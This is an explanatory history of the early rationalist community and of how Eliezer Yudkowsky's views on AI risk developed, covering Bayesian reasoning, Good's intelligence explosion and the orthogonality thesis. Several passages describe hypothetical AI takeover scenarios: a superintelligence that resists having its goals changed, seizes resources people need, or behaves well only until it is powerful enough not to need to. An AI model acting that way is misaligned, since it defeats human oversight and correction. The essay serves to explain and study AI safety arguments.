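# Rationality, Belief Change and AI Risk in the Early Rationalist Community

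## The communities, the terms and the argument about AI

The rationalist community is a loose network of mailing lists, blogs, nonprofit organisations and local groups that formed mostly online in the 2000s. Its members worked on why people misjudge evidence and whether they can learn to reason better. They also worked on the possibility that machines more intelligent than people might one day endanger humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), did more than anyone to bring the two subjects together. Many readers who came for the writing on reasoning became interested in the risk from AI, and some of them ended up working on it full time.

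Psychologists had studied errors of judgement since the early 1970s without arriving at any particular view of AI, so it is not obvious why a group of people who wanted to think more clearly came to worry about superintelligent machines. There are several possible explanations, and comparing them requires knowing the history, the vocabulary and the argument about AI.

### From the Extropians to CFAR

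The community grew through a series of mailing lists, sites and organisations, so it has no single starting date. Some of the same people were involved at each stage. Most of the dates below come from Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*.

| When | What began | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 or 1992 | Extropians | A mailing list for technological optimists, with life extension, nanotechnology and machine intelligence among its topics |
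| February 2000 | SL4 | A mailing list on superintelligent AI and other extreme future technologies |
| July 2000 | Singularity Institute | A nonprofit for Yudkowsky's work on AI; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias | A group blog on human judgement, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers |
| February to March 2009 | LessWrong | A community site on rationality, with Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts as its first content |
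| July 2011 to May 2012 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | A nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The date for the Extropians list comes from Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, who recalled in a 1999 message, *Re: Nextropians*, that it began "in 1991 or 1992". CFAR's founders filed its papers in July 2011 but didn't announce the name until May 2012, so 2012 is usually given as the founding year. The sources conflict on SL4. LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* states that Yudkowsky created it "around 2001", but Rice, citing the list's archive, dates the first email to 6 February 2000, which seems the safer date.

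The work on AI came before the essays on reasoning. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins more than six years before anybody posted on Overcoming Bias, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Most readers found the essays first and came to the subject of AI through them.

SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four". *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, recounts that Yudkowsky thought most people could not talk coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already knew, and that he wanted a place for the most shocking material. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, that preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. According to the memoir, the main topic was whether a machine with general intelligence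 would be safe or dangerous by default.

The memoir also recalls Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney from those years, though its author cannot say for certain who belonged to which list. Both are among the 21 contributors listed on an early snapshot of Overcoming Bias, as is the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was already writing about the dangers of advanced technology. But the snapshot also lists people with no particular connection to AI, such as the economist Justin Wolfers, so Overcoming Bias was not simply a continuation of SL4. LessWrong, which followed it, was by its own account busiest from 2011 to 2013 and quietest in 2016 and 2017.

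### What "rationality" meant

The EA Forum describes LessWrong as a site for improving "epistemic and instrumental rationality". Epistemic rationality means forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality means choosing actions that achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Both terms have roots in psychology, statistics and economics, and the community often drew on all three fields in the same essay.

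The psychology came from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in the 1970s that people judge probabilities with mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that usually work but fail in predictable ways. These systematic errors are called cognitive biases. In a famous 1983 experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. About 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. They had to be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, later argued that intelligence tests mostly fail to measure the ability to avoid such mistakes. If he is right, very clever people can be quite irrational and may need to learn rationality as a separate skill.

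Calling a judgement an error requires a standard for the correct answer. For beliefs, the community's standard was Bayesian updating, which means revising a claim's probability according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim has a starting probability, or "prior", of 1 per cent, and one then finds evidence that would appear 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. The claim's probability rises to about 8 per cent.

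The tempting answer is something like 90 per cent. Imagine, though, 1,000 claims of this kind. Ten are true, and the evidence turns up for nine of them. The other 990 are false, and the evidence turns up for 99 of those. So among the 108 claims with the evidence behind them only nine are true:

P(claim | evidence) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8%

The claim is now eight times as probable as it was, but still probably false. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would take it to 45 per cent, and a third to 88. Someone who follows the rule can therefore begin by thinking an idea far-fetched and end up believing it, without being unreasonable at any point.

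Evidence cannot change a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A Gizmodo article illustrates this with the statistician I. J. Good, who gave the existence of God a small positive probability. If he had set it at zero, even God's appearance could not have changed his mind.

For actions the standard was expected utility, an idea economists use to describe rational choice:

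Choose the action *a* with the highest EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome. A goal-directed agent here means any system that chooses roughly this way, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. The rule allows almost any U, so an agent can be perfectly rational in pursuit of money, chess victories or paperclips.

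In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization is steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, and "cross-domain" means being able to do this in many different areas. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, was very good at chess but could do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky added that the definition was part of his own theory, and that people could ask what a very capable machine might do without accepting it.

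### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs and was among the first advocates of the Bayesian approach to statistics. So the most famous argument about superintelligent machines did come from a Bayesian, though Bayes' theorem plays no part in it. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that the survival of humanity depended on building such a machine soon. The argument itself takes up a few lines:

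1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, in what Good named an "intelligence explosion". Human intelligence would fall far behind.
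5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make.

Step 1 is a definition, and step 2 is close to a truism. The weak points are the assumptions that somebody builds the first machine, that the machine uses its ability, and that each round of improvement leads to another of comparable size.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010), a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, made these assumptions explicit by restating the argument as three premises that an opponent could deny. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human "before long", by which he meant within centuries. The second is that if there is such AI, there will "soon" be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence, which he put as far above the most intelligent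 human as that human is above a mouse. By "soon" he meant within decades. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a decision to prevent the research. Chalmers also had to assume that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between systems, and he admitted that a critic might reject this.

For the first step, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave roughly as a human does and so would count as AI. John Searle and other philosophers had objected that a system could behave like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers replied that this objection did not matter for his purpose, because a system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. In 2010 he thought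 human-level AI somewhat more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. Good had made a bolder prediction, which proved wrong, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century.

Most of the disagreement is about the last step, from somewhat superhuman to vastly superhuman. Its key assumption, which Chalmers later called the "proportionality thesis", is that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky compared this step to a nuclear reactor, in which the course of the reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. If *k* had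 been just under 1, the reaction would have died out.

How quickly a self-improving AI would become more capable depends on the returns to each improvement. If each gain in ability takes exponentially more effort than the one before, returns shrink quickly and the intelligence explosion peters out. If returns roughly match those of the world economy, growth speeds up gradually. If they are much higher, one system might get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected high returns, as he had when he debated Hanson in 2008, but by 2013 he was presenting the size of the returns as an open problem. Good had been much more certain, saying the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

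The word "singularity" has been used for both an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better minds, and a "speed explosion", in which they design faster chips and so work faster on the next ones. Chalmers distinguished the two, and either could happen without the other.

### The separate premise about values

Nothing so far is a reason for alarm. A machine that far surpassed us might cure diseases and end poverty, and Good plainly hoped for something of the kind. But his sentence about the last invention ended with a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a copy of the science-fiction writer's 1993 essay, included the condition when quoting Good. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both ended the quotation just before it, although each discussed the issue it raised separately. Chalmers wrote that whether an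 explosion would be good or bad depends on the relationship between intelligence and value.

The case for danger depends on the premise that a very capable machine need not share human values. Yudkowsky defended this premise, known as the orthogonality thesis, with an argument drawn directly from the expected-utility rule. Suppose a machine can work out how many paperclips each action would lead to, which is a purely factual question. If the answers control its motors so that it always takes the action leading to the most paperclips, the machine is an agent that pursues paperclips. Making it better at answering factual questions makes it better at getting paperclips, but gives it no reason to pursue anything else.

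A machine that wants odd things might still be harmless, so the argument includes a further claim, which Yudkowsky credited to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and to Bostrom (2012), that very different goals call for the same means. An agent that wanted to fill the galaxy with happy civilisations would need matter and energy, and so would one that wanted to fill it with giant cheesecakes. Both would do better if they were smarter, and both would resist having their goals changed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short statement of the Singularity Institute's case, illustrates this last point with Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die.

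They concluded that the danger comes from indifference, not malice. A superintelligent machine might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live. It might also behave well only until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to. Such a machine could pose an existential risk, meaning one that could end intelligent life or permanently destroy much of its potential.

The paperclip argument establishes that a mind with alien goals could exist, but not that engineers are likely to build one. To argue that this was likely, Yudkowsky relied on a claim that human values are too complicated to write down in any simple instruction, such as "make humans happy", so a machine with slightly wrong goals is much easier to build than one with the right ones. That claim is open to dispute, and even he did not treat disaster as inevitable. The Singularity Institute's whole purpose was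 to work out how to build "Friendly AI", a powerful AI whose goals are, and stay, good for humanity. Yudkowsky thought this was possible in principle but difficult in practice.

### Why the two subjects needed a link

Neither argument mentions human bias. A reader can accept Good's reasoning without knowing any psychology of judgement, and can study that psychology without asking what goals a machine might have. The argument about values uses expected utility to describe the machine, which is not in itself a reason to teach expected utility to people. LessWrong opened with a temporary rule against discussing AI. In their 2010 statement, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the connection only part of one sentence. They wrote that knowledge of the biases that distort thinking about catastrophes could improve humanity's chances, as could better forecasting and better ways of pooling expert opinion.

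So something else has to account for the union, and there are five main candidates:

- The two subjects share a theory, because probability and expected utility describe both how people ought to reason and how a powerful machine would act.
- Rationality is preparation for a hard question, since nobody can run the experiment of building a superintelligence to see what happens, and ordinary habits of thought may not be good enough for judging the matter in advance.
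- The writing on rationality was a form of recruitment, a way to find and train people for work on AI safety, which is among the purposes that LessWrong Wiki attributes to Yudkowsky.
- The link lies in the founder's own interests, for Yudkowsky was already set on building Friendly AI when, as the SL4 participant's memoir recalls, he became absorbed in heuristics, biases and Bayes' theorem.
- Both subjects appealed to a shared audience, part of which had already gathered on the Extropians and SL4 lists before Overcoming Bias existed.

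## How Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI, 1996 to 2006

Yudkowsky spent his late teens trying to bring about superintelligence as quickly as he could. By about 2003 he believed that his plan would have killed everyone, and that he had missed this for six years because he had reasoned badly. He then studied how to reason better and tried to teach it to others.

The evidence for this story comes from what Yudkowsky wrote at the time, in messages, papers and web pages, and from a series of autobiographical posts he wrote for Overcoming Bias in 2008. The posts explain much more than the earlier writing, but they rely on his memory. In one of them, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) admitted that he couldn't stand to reread his old writing, that people who had been present had already corrected him once, and that he wasn't sure what order events happened in, "let alone what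 year".

### The argument for hurrying

In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky announced in *Sites* (1996), a mailing-list message, that he had published two web pages. One offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He later wrote in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999) that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors".

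Part of his reason was fear of other technologies. In a message of December 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that AI would end human history "before it gets ugly", by which he meant nanotechnological warfare and the like. He admitted that nobody could know what the machines would do afterwards, but thought it "probably better" than waiting for humans to blow themselves up. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalled assuming that any movement towards superintelligence was "a pure good without a hint of danger". In the 1999 message, however, he seems to have considered AI a gamble worth taking.

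The other part was a belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Yudkowsky told Nick Bostrom in February 1999, "Your posthumans will find their own goals." He claimed to have a formal result showing that a certain kind of reasoning system would generate goals whatever goals it started with, and Bostrom replied in disbelief.

Yudkowsky later reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero, and it makes no difference what anyone does. So one may as well act as if life has a meaning. People have argued about what that meaning is for thousands of years without settling it, so the sensible course is to build something clever enough to find out. In the notation of expected utility, with *p* as the probability that life has a meaning and V(*a*) as the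 true value of an action's results:

EU(*a*) = *p* × V(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is zero for every action, so it can't affect the choice. On this view, anyone who objected that the machine might kill everybody was claiming either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, they had no grounds to object.

Dan Fabulich found a hole in this at the time. In March 1999, Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" were not the only possibilities. Goals might be subjective, with value to the person who holds them and not to anyone else. If he was right, the zero in the formula has to go. Write W(*a*) for how much the people affected value the results:

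EU(*a*) = *p* × V(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × W(*a*)

Now the second term does affect the choice, because people generally prefer not to be killed, whether or not the universe has a purpose.

By 2008 Yudkowsky thought he had also been wrong to equate what people mean by "right" with whatever would compel any possible mind to act. If the two are different, a machine could understand human morality perfectly and have no motive to follow it.

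### Friendly AI as a backup plan

Yudkowsky arrived at something close to Fabulich's point in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he described a passing thought that some people might want an AI to do particular things, "such as not kill them", even if life was meaningless. He first answered that in a meaningless universe it wouldn't be particularly right to respect their wishes. But such people would have a reason to oppose his project. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for it, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to fund something he would regret. So he began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality, in case it didn't find one for itself. He did not mention Fabulich in this account.

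The Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000, grew out of a wish to reach the Singularity sooner. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) had proposed creating an institution to help bring it about. In a note added after the institute was founded, he described much of that plan as obsolete and said that the institute did not then intend to develop AI by an open-source method. This matches the 2008 posts, which describe him giving up an open-source "Manhattan Project" at around this time.

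Yudkowsky's work on fallback morality grew into *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which was close to a book. He defined its subject as getting AI systems to benefit humans and not harm them once they could make real-world plans. The definition had to cover machines far more intelligent than humans, so he ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He argued that such safeguards might work for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term". He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force.

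By 2001, Yudkowsky already knew the kind of scenario that later made the subject famous. He had an imagined sceptic describe an AI that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an old problem in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity on the way. The scenario did not worry him much. He replied that everyone who hears the story knows the result is unfriendly, so the problem might not arise if engineers could build an AI that fully understood what people know when they make that judgement. His ideal machine would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. This was still very different from the original plan, because somebody had to build that understanding into the AI.

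*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and Yudkowsky's 2008 recollections differ in emphasis. In 2008 he recalled that he had regarded Friendly AI as a "contingency plan" for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. The opening of the 2001 text doesn't suggest this. There he described the stakes as "simply, the future of humanity". He may have believed both, or he may have put the case more strongly in public than he felt it. The sources agree on policy. In the 2008 posts he describes himself repeating his old arguments against banning or regulating technology, and the 2001 contents page marks both "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" with a minus sign.

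### The collapse of the old view

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divided intelligence into five layers, from lowest to highest: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether this AI design was rather close to a human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would be too hard for human engineers to build. He later regarded this answer as an excuse, comparing himself to someone who doesn't understand flight and so supposes that a flying machine needs feathers.

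He traced the decisive change to a science-fiction story he never finished. Its plot involved a mindless physical effect that forced a particular outcome. If the effect forced C, it also forced B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. He had been thinking of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. The effect in his story resembled both in that it steered events into a small set of possible futures. He called anything that did this an "optimization process".

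The new term changed which questions seemed natural. Someone who thinks of a superintelligence as a wise mind can sensibly ask whether it would see that its goals were bad and choose better ones. The question makes much less sense if the superintelligence is a process that pushes the future towards wherever it happens to be aimed. Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. The design had never specified a goal, and such tools would help with almost any goal.

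In *Rationality, intelligence, evolution*, a message to SL4 on 18 September, Yudkowsky (2002) described evolution as an accidental, imperfect approximation of Bayes' theorem. The genes of the next generation depend on what worked for the last one, which is a crude way of learning from evidence. He described humans as imperfect approximations too, and defined rationality as how consistently human reasoning follows the theorem. So more than four years before Overcoming Bias began, he was using one standard for people, evolution and the minds he hoped to build. This is good evidence that a shared theory connected rationality and AI in his mind, although it doesn't show that the theory later attracted readers.

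The date of the final break is less certain. Yudkowsky put it in late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), but *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a later guide to the series by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts it in 2003. A commenter on the 2008 posts thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky remembered, and recalled "intense relief" when the Friendly AI document appeared. The commenter and Yudkowsky may have had different events in mind, since a reader could have seen him begin to discuss the danger in his published work in 2001 without knowing how lightly he took it.

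Yudkowsky wrote that when the break came, he saw that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready" in a field where people gained status by being ready to write code. He compared his earlier self to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt. He had known that technology could kill people, but he hadn't felt that the same could happen to the future he was counting on. He wrote that he "hadn't been updating" for the previous six years.

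Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence, but he no longer believed it would turn out well by itself, and he gave up his plan to start before he understood the problem. The New Statesman (2025) wrote that he had "dramatically changed his mind" since the early 2000s and now expects AI to kill everyone. That description combines two changes, since he came to expect that outcome only after 2006.

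Some AI researchers thought Yudkowsky's new caution was self-defeating. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that a group that insisted on solving Friendliness first would probably finish after everyone else, and might miss important things by working without a concrete design. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness wasn't a part one could add to a finished machine, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". Legg answered that this only meant a small group was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods, and so was unlikely to affect the future, from which another commenter concluded "then we're all doomed."

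### Was it an error of reasoning?

Yudkowsky concluded that he had gone wrong by examining his own position less severely than other people's. He denied that his love of technology or his admiration for intelligence had been the real trouble. He was good at finding flaws in others' arguments, and he thought the same scrutiny would have led him to find the gap in his own position and reject it. Psychologists call this uneven scrutiny motivated scepticism, in which people accept a belief they like if the evidence allows it but accept one they dislike only if the evidence forces them to.

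He also criticised himself for changing his mind too gradually. In 2001 he admitted a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later 20 per cent, but each time he adjusted his arguments and kept the plan. His strategy of getting any superintelligence by any method depended on superintelligence being safe, so even a 20 per cent chance that it wasn't should have been enough to halt the work. Bayes' theorem prescribes small changes in probability when evidence arrives in small pieces, but he failed to update the beliefs and plans that depended on those probabilities, a mistake in what LessWrong's members later called belief propagation.

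Fabulich's message is the best evidence that a careful thinker could have caught Yudkowsky's mistake sooner, since Fabulich caught one of the central errors in 1999 and told him about it.

Other parts of the story fit the lesson less well. Yudkowsky had practised what he called "Traditional Rationality" for years, and it didn't prevent his mistake. He changed his mind because of scruples about a donor, a perfectionist's dislike of loose ends, a good question from a reader and an unfinished story. He said his reasons for starting on the problem of machine morality hardly mattered, because working on the details made him better at it. He also conceded that in 1997 he might not have been able to produce the correct theory "out of thin air", which suggests that his mistake came as much from a missing idea as from bias.

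The psychology of bias probably didn't cause the change either. Yudkowsky never attended college, as Horgan noted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and he had no easy access to a university library. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) says he first came across the research on a web page adapted from a slide presentation, and was so surprised that he wrote to ask whether the experiments were real. He still didn't read the standard collection, *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, until Gilliam bought him a copy. In a comment under *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, Gilliam connected the gift with his annoyance in 2002 and 2003 at Yudkowsky's joke that nothing worth reading was offline. The book therefore arrived at about the time of the final break, or after it, and gave Yudkowsky a good explanation of a mistake he was already discovering by other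 means.

### Teaching Bayes' theorem

Yudkowsky had thought of himself as a Bayesian since an argument about a puzzle. A mathematician remarks that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. What is the chance that both are boys? The usual answer is one in three, because the possibilities are boy-boy, boy-girl and girl-boy. Yudkowsky said one in two. A mother with one of each could just as easily have mentioned the girl, so only half of such mothers would have mentioned the boy. The one-in-three answer would be correct if somebody had asked her whether she had a boy.

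Yudkowsky then thought of the theorem as a handy tool. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, persuaded him that it was closer to a law. Jaynes would solve a problem by several legitimate methods, get the same answer each time, and then find the illegitimate step that had led someone else to a different answer. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the people who told him how they would make an AI friendly, no two of whom agreed. He decided to throw out his theories and accept only designs he understood well enough to see why they had to be that way.

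It is a very high standard, and readers in 2008 questioned it. One asked for ten or twenty scientists who had made discoveries that way. Another called the first two chapters of Jaynes's book "absolutely, wretchedly awful" and full of technical mistakes. Yudkowsky's defence depends on the subject, because most scientists can try again after a failure, whereas he believed that the first failure with a superintelligence could leave no chance to do so.

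According to LessWrong's account of its history, Yudkowsky often expressed annoyance and disappointment on the SL4 mailing list that people could not think in ways he found obviously rational. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and largely stopped posting to work on AI safety. When that work went more slowly than he wanted, he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought it required, hoping to find and train researchers. Members of the site wrote this account later. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts suggest he also had a more personal motive, since he described them as something like the letter he wished he could have sent to his younger self.

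The clearest product of those years is Yudkowsky's 2003 online tutorial, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*. It promised "an excruciatingly gentle introduction" for people whose friends kept talking about the theorem and who had looked it up and found only an equation. The tutorial explains the theorem without relying on ideas about superintelligence, and its main example is a test for breast cancer. A positive result raises a woman's chance of having cancer from 1 per cent to 7.8 per cent. When researchers asked doctors for the second figure, most guessed about ten times as much.

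### Two chapters on catastrophe

Yudkowsky brought the subjects together in 2006, when he drafted two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 academic collection edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. One chapter is about biases that affect how people judge catastrophes, and the other is about AI.

In the best-known experiment in the first chapter, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds hardly changed what people would pay, an effect known as scope insensitivity. Yudkowsky suspected that something similar happens with human deaths, and that people who would never hurt a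 child can discuss human extinction as if it were an abstract puzzle.

The bird study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Its designers also told the groups what share of the bird population was at stake, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so people who noticed the percentages had some reason to give similar answers. The economist Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found that in most of them people were willing to pay more for larger benefits. But the amount they will pay usually grows much less than the benefit does, so there is good evidence that people are only weakly sensitive to scale, and much less evidence that they ignore it entirely.

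Yudkowsky illustrated the conjunction fallacy, the error behind the Linda problem, with a 1982 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the probability both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone, yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14 per cent for suspension alone.

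Vivid detail also affects what people will pay. Eric Johnson and colleagues asked business students who were about to visit Thailand how much they would spend on insurance against terrorism. On average, one group would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, another $13.90 to cover the flights both ways, and a third only $7.44 to cover the entire trip, including both flights.

Psychologists have reproduced the conjunction fallacy many times, but how often people commit it depends on the setting. Fewer people make the mistake when asked how many people out of a hundred fit each description. The economists Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found in 2010 that small payments for correct answers also reduced it, and that letting people discuss the Linda problem in groups reduced it much more. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach better reasoning, but they also mean that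 one can't assume a group of experts arguing about AI will err as badly as a student filling in a form.

Scope insensitivity could lead people to neglect a danger to everyone alive, but the conjunction fallacy and the insurance study suggest that a detailed story of doom will frighten them too much. The case for danger from AI is often a detailed story. If it needs five things to happen, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, every step sounds likely, but the probability of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

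Yudkowsky knew this, and warned in the same chapter that futurists could produce long, detailed and convincing histories of the future that were very unlikely to come true. He replied that human extinction is a disjunction, an event that can happen in any one of several ways, and that people tend to underestimate the probability of such events. Five independent dangers with a 5 per cent chance each give a 23 per cent chance that at least one occurs. This is a fair reply about extinction in general, but it is weaker for AI, because several conditions must all hold. Somebody has to build the machine, it has to become very powerful, its goals have to be wrong and nobody must be able to stop it. Each condition could come about in many ways, which raises the total probability again. Whether people are too worried or not worried enough therefore depends on facts about AI that can't be learned from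 the psychology.

He came close to conceding this at the end of the chapter, where he wrote that someone who knows a little psychology can be tempted to analyse opponents' biases instead of learning the technical subject. He asked readers to deal with factual errors first. In the second chapter, he tried to do that for AI. He developed Good's argument about self-improving machines and treated one bias as especially serious, the habit of imagining every mind as human. His example was the covers of old pulp magazines, on which alien monsters carried off women in torn dresses. The artists had apparently never wondered why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. He argued that people likewise expect a machine to be kind or rebellious because a person would be. He had once made the same mistake himself when he expected a superintelligence to care about what was right.

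Yudkowsky gave a twenty-minute version of the bias chapter at the Singularity Institute's 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) found him condescending and the argument poor. The reporter wrote that people are sensible to judge a detailed story more plausible, because they know that events have causes, and that plausible doesn't mean probable. This objection is reasonable for some versions of the Linda problem, but it doesn't explain the answers of the forecasters in Istanbul, who gave numerical probabilities.

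The reporter's better objection was that people disagree about which threats matter, and settling this takes values and politics as well as calculation. Bias research can show that someone has ignored the difference between a thousand deaths and a million, but it can't determine how much a society should give up to make an uncertain disaster slightly less likely. Yudkowsky had ended by asking why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to its existence. The reporter replied that if we spent all our money on preventing extinction, we would lose sight of what we live for, although Yudkowsky had asked only why we spent so little.

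## The Sequences as one theory of human and machine reasoning

Yudkowsky's 2006 chapters discussed the psychology of bias alongside the danger from AI. In the essays that followed, he tried to derive both from a single account of what reasoning is. He began posting on Overcoming Bias in November 2006 and wrote almost daily for long stretches until 2009. The essays from those years, which readers call the Sequences, start with questions such as what evidence is and why people so rarely change their minds. They go on to evolution, quantum physics, the meaning of "right" and what a good future might be like. Yudkowsky later guessed that they had taken him two years to write and would take a reader at least a month. In 2015 MIRI published a large selection of them as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

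Yudkowsky gave two quite different defences of spending a month preparing for a conversation about AI: a theoretical one in 2009 and a practical one in 2011.

### The cause he left out

Yudkowsky at first avoided telling readers what the essays were for. In *Something to Protect*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people become really good at reasoning only when something matters to them more than their pride in being rational. He asked readers to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of saving 500 and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. Certainty feels more responsible, but the gamble saves 450 people on average. Yudkowsky thought a frightened parent would do the calculation if their daughter were one of the 500 and they didn't know which. Her chance of survival would be 80 per cent with the safe option and 90 per cent with the gamble.

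Yudkowsky didn't say in the essay what he was protecting. The first commenter guessed that it was AI. Another suspected that the whole project was meant to attract libertarians and people who hoped to live indefinitely, and to label everyone else irrational. When someone complained that they couldn't see what Yudkowsky had at stake, he replied that naming it would have turned the essay into "overt propaganda".

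One critic objected that anyone who values a cause above rationality will drop rationality as soon as the two conflict. Another reader answered that caring about a result is what makes people give up methods that don't work. Yudkowsky's life supports both views. In the late 1990s he cared about the Singularity more than anything else, and this made him careless. He became much more careful once he was afraid of what he might build.

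Yudkowsky also advised readers not to look for a cause, since they would probably settle on a cliché. If they learned to multiply, he thought, they might recognise an important one when they saw it. This is about as close as he came in 2008 to describing a path from the study of reasoning to AI risk, and it did not work for everyone. A reader who mainly wanted to believe true things asked whether he was doomed. Yudkowsky couldn't tell him, because he had come across his own cause without looking for it. About a decade after the essay appeared, another reader wrote that he had been returning to it for some seven years and still had nothing to protect.

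Yudkowsky named his cause in February 2009, writing that most of what he did differently from other people came from two unusual beliefs. The first was that intelligence is "a manifestation of order rather than chaos", which he thought explained both his study of rationality and his work on AI. If good thinking follows laws, a person can learn them and an engineer can build a machine that obeys them. He expected even aliens with very different values to have the same Bayes' theorem. The second belief was that humanity's future could be far better than its past, which gave him a reason to do this work.

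The belief that intelligence follows laws gives reason for alarm about AI only if one also accepts that a machine can reason perfectly and still have the wrong goals. Without that premise, someone could hold the same belief and conclude that intelligent machines will be very reliable.

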